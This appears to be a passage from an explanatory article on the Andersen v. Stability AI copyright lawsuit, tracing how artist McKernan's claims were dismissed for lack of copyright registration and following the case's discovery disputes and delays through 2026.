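On October 30, 2023, Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely granted the companies' motions to dismiss the lawsuit (*Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2023). He let the artists rewrite most of their claims. But because neither McKernan nor Ortiz had a valid copyright registration, he dismissed their copyright claims with prejudice, which meant they could not bring them again. *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial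 Intelligence Lawsuit*, by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represents Midjourney, adds that Orrick limited Andersen's claim to images registered by the time of the lawsuit.

American artists own the copyright in a painting as soon as they make it, but they generally can't sue for infringement until the U.S. Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. An artist who registered before the copying began can ask for statutory damages, which the court sets, usually up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the copying was willful. An artist who registered later has to prove actual losses or the copier's profits from the work, and McKernan's income figures show how hard that could be.

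Many freelance artists don't register their work. In 2023 the basic online fee for one work by one artist was $45, so registering fifty paintings would have cost $2,250, or about 7% of McKernan's usual annual income. Until 2022, McKernan had little reason to expect to need to sue anyone. Still, the registration rule is clear, and the judge had little choice. He did not decide whether the companies had copied McKernan's paintings or whether they were allowed to.

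In *Case updates* on their Stable Diffusion Litigation website, the artists' lawyers called the order positive because the most significant claim, over Stability AI's use of images for training, survived. The order was positive for the case as a whole, but it was a serious defeat for McKernan because only Andersen could still pursue that claim.

### What was left for McKernan

McKernan stayed in the case. The artists filed an amended complaint on November 29, 2023. It added seven plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which the artists said had helped train Stable Diffusion. Orrick issued tentative rulings on the companies' new motions to dismiss on May 7, 2024, according to the docket in The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*. McKernan attended the hearing that month.

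Judge Orrick ruled on the motions to dismiss on August 12, 2024. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) sets out who brought each claim. *Judge Orrick denies in part motion to dismiss* (2024), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, summarizes the results.

| Claim in the first amended complaint | Defendants | Was it McKernan's? | Result in August 2024 |
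|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | All four | No | Went ahead |
| False endorsement and imitation of an artist's distinctive look | Midjourney | No | Went ahead |
| Removal of copyright information, such as the artist's name | Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney | Yes | Dismissed with prejudice |
| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | Probably | Dismissed with prejudice |
| Unjust enrichment | All four | Yes, though only probably against DeviantArt | Dismissed, but the artists could try again |

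The blog called the decision "a very big win" for the artists, though every claim that went ahead belonged to artists other than McKernan. Orrick accepted that the plaintiffs had plausibly explained how a trained model might contain compressed copies of pictures, an argument that had looked weak in the original complaint. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true, so Orrick wasn't deciding how Stable Diffusion works.

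The false endorsement claim must have been especially frustrating for McKernan. It falls under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, and deals with the commercial use of artists' names, one of McKernan's main complaints. The artists brought it for the five plaintiffs on a list of names that Midjourney had disclosed: Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye. McKernan could show thousands of prompts containing their name but was apparently not on the list. The amended complaint also dropped the original claim under California's right of publicity, which had covered McKernan.

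That left unjust enrichment, the claim that the companies had unfairly profited at the artists' expense. Orrick said the artists could refile this claim only if they found a version that federal copyright law didn't override. They filed another complaint on October 31, 2024. By the fall of 2026, only copyright claims against all four companies and Lanham Act claims against Midjourney remained, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), an item on a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

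McKernan therefore probably has no active claim of their own. One possible exception is a new copyright claim against Runway, which was not yet a defendant when Orrick dismissed the first copyright claims. Ortiz brought such an individual claim in 2023, presumably over work registered after the lawsuit began, and McKernan could in principle have done the same later.

It is also unclear whether McKernan is still formally a plaintiff. In January 2026 the parties' *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Man Statement* (2026) listed seven artists to whom Midjourney had recently sent written questions, and McKernan was not among them. Jingna Zhang was not listed either, although ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the artists were trying to add allegations about Zhang's registered works. So the omission may only mean that Midjourney had no questions for McKernan about the remaining claims.

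McKernan could still benefit from a victory without a claim of their own. The first amended complaint kept the broad class that the artists had proposed in January 2023. That class would seek a court order against the companies and was open to artists without registered works. If the court approves a class on those terms, McKernan should belong to it. Some of the classes seeking money were limited to artists with registered works.

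### Evidence, delays and a hearing in 2027

The lawsuit then moved into discovery, in which each side has to give the other documents and answer questions. In June 2025, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros ruled that Midjourney had to produce only the training data that came from LAION. *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025) makes it harder to find out whether Midjourney also got paintings such as McKernan's from other sources.

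Cisneros also stopped the artists from showing the companies' most confidential material to their chosen expert, Ben Zhao, who leads the lab behind Glaze and Nightshade, tools that interfere with image generators. Because of that work, she considered him a "functional competitor" of the companies, as Konnath (2025) reported in *Artists' Expert Can't View Some Material In Stability AI Row*. Orrick upheld the restriction that August in *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025).

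US courts haven't settled the larger question of whether AI training is fair use. Judges have accepted the defense for training by Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria grants extension to schedule in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). The New York Times and OpenAI were still arguing their case in September 2026, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

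The artists who sued first will have to wait longer than many others for a decision. In early 2026, Orrick moved their hearing on summary judgment, where he could decide issues without a trial, from November 4, 2026 to February 17, 2027. The artists had asked for the delay, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). After they asked for another, Orrick moved the hearing on September 28, 2026 to September 29, 2027. He will also consider then whether the artists can represent a class. He wrote that he didn't expect to allow more delays, according to PayAuthors. The first expert reports are due on December 8, 2026, and there is no trial date.

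One factor in fair use is harm to the market for the original work, which is partly why Cisneros ordered Stability AI to give the artists a list of its business customers. In November 2026 she ordered the artists to list all their art-related income from 2020 through 2025 by source, but not to hand over tax returns, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. If McKernan is still a plaintiff and the order applies to them, their answer should show how much of the missing $10,000 came from commissions.
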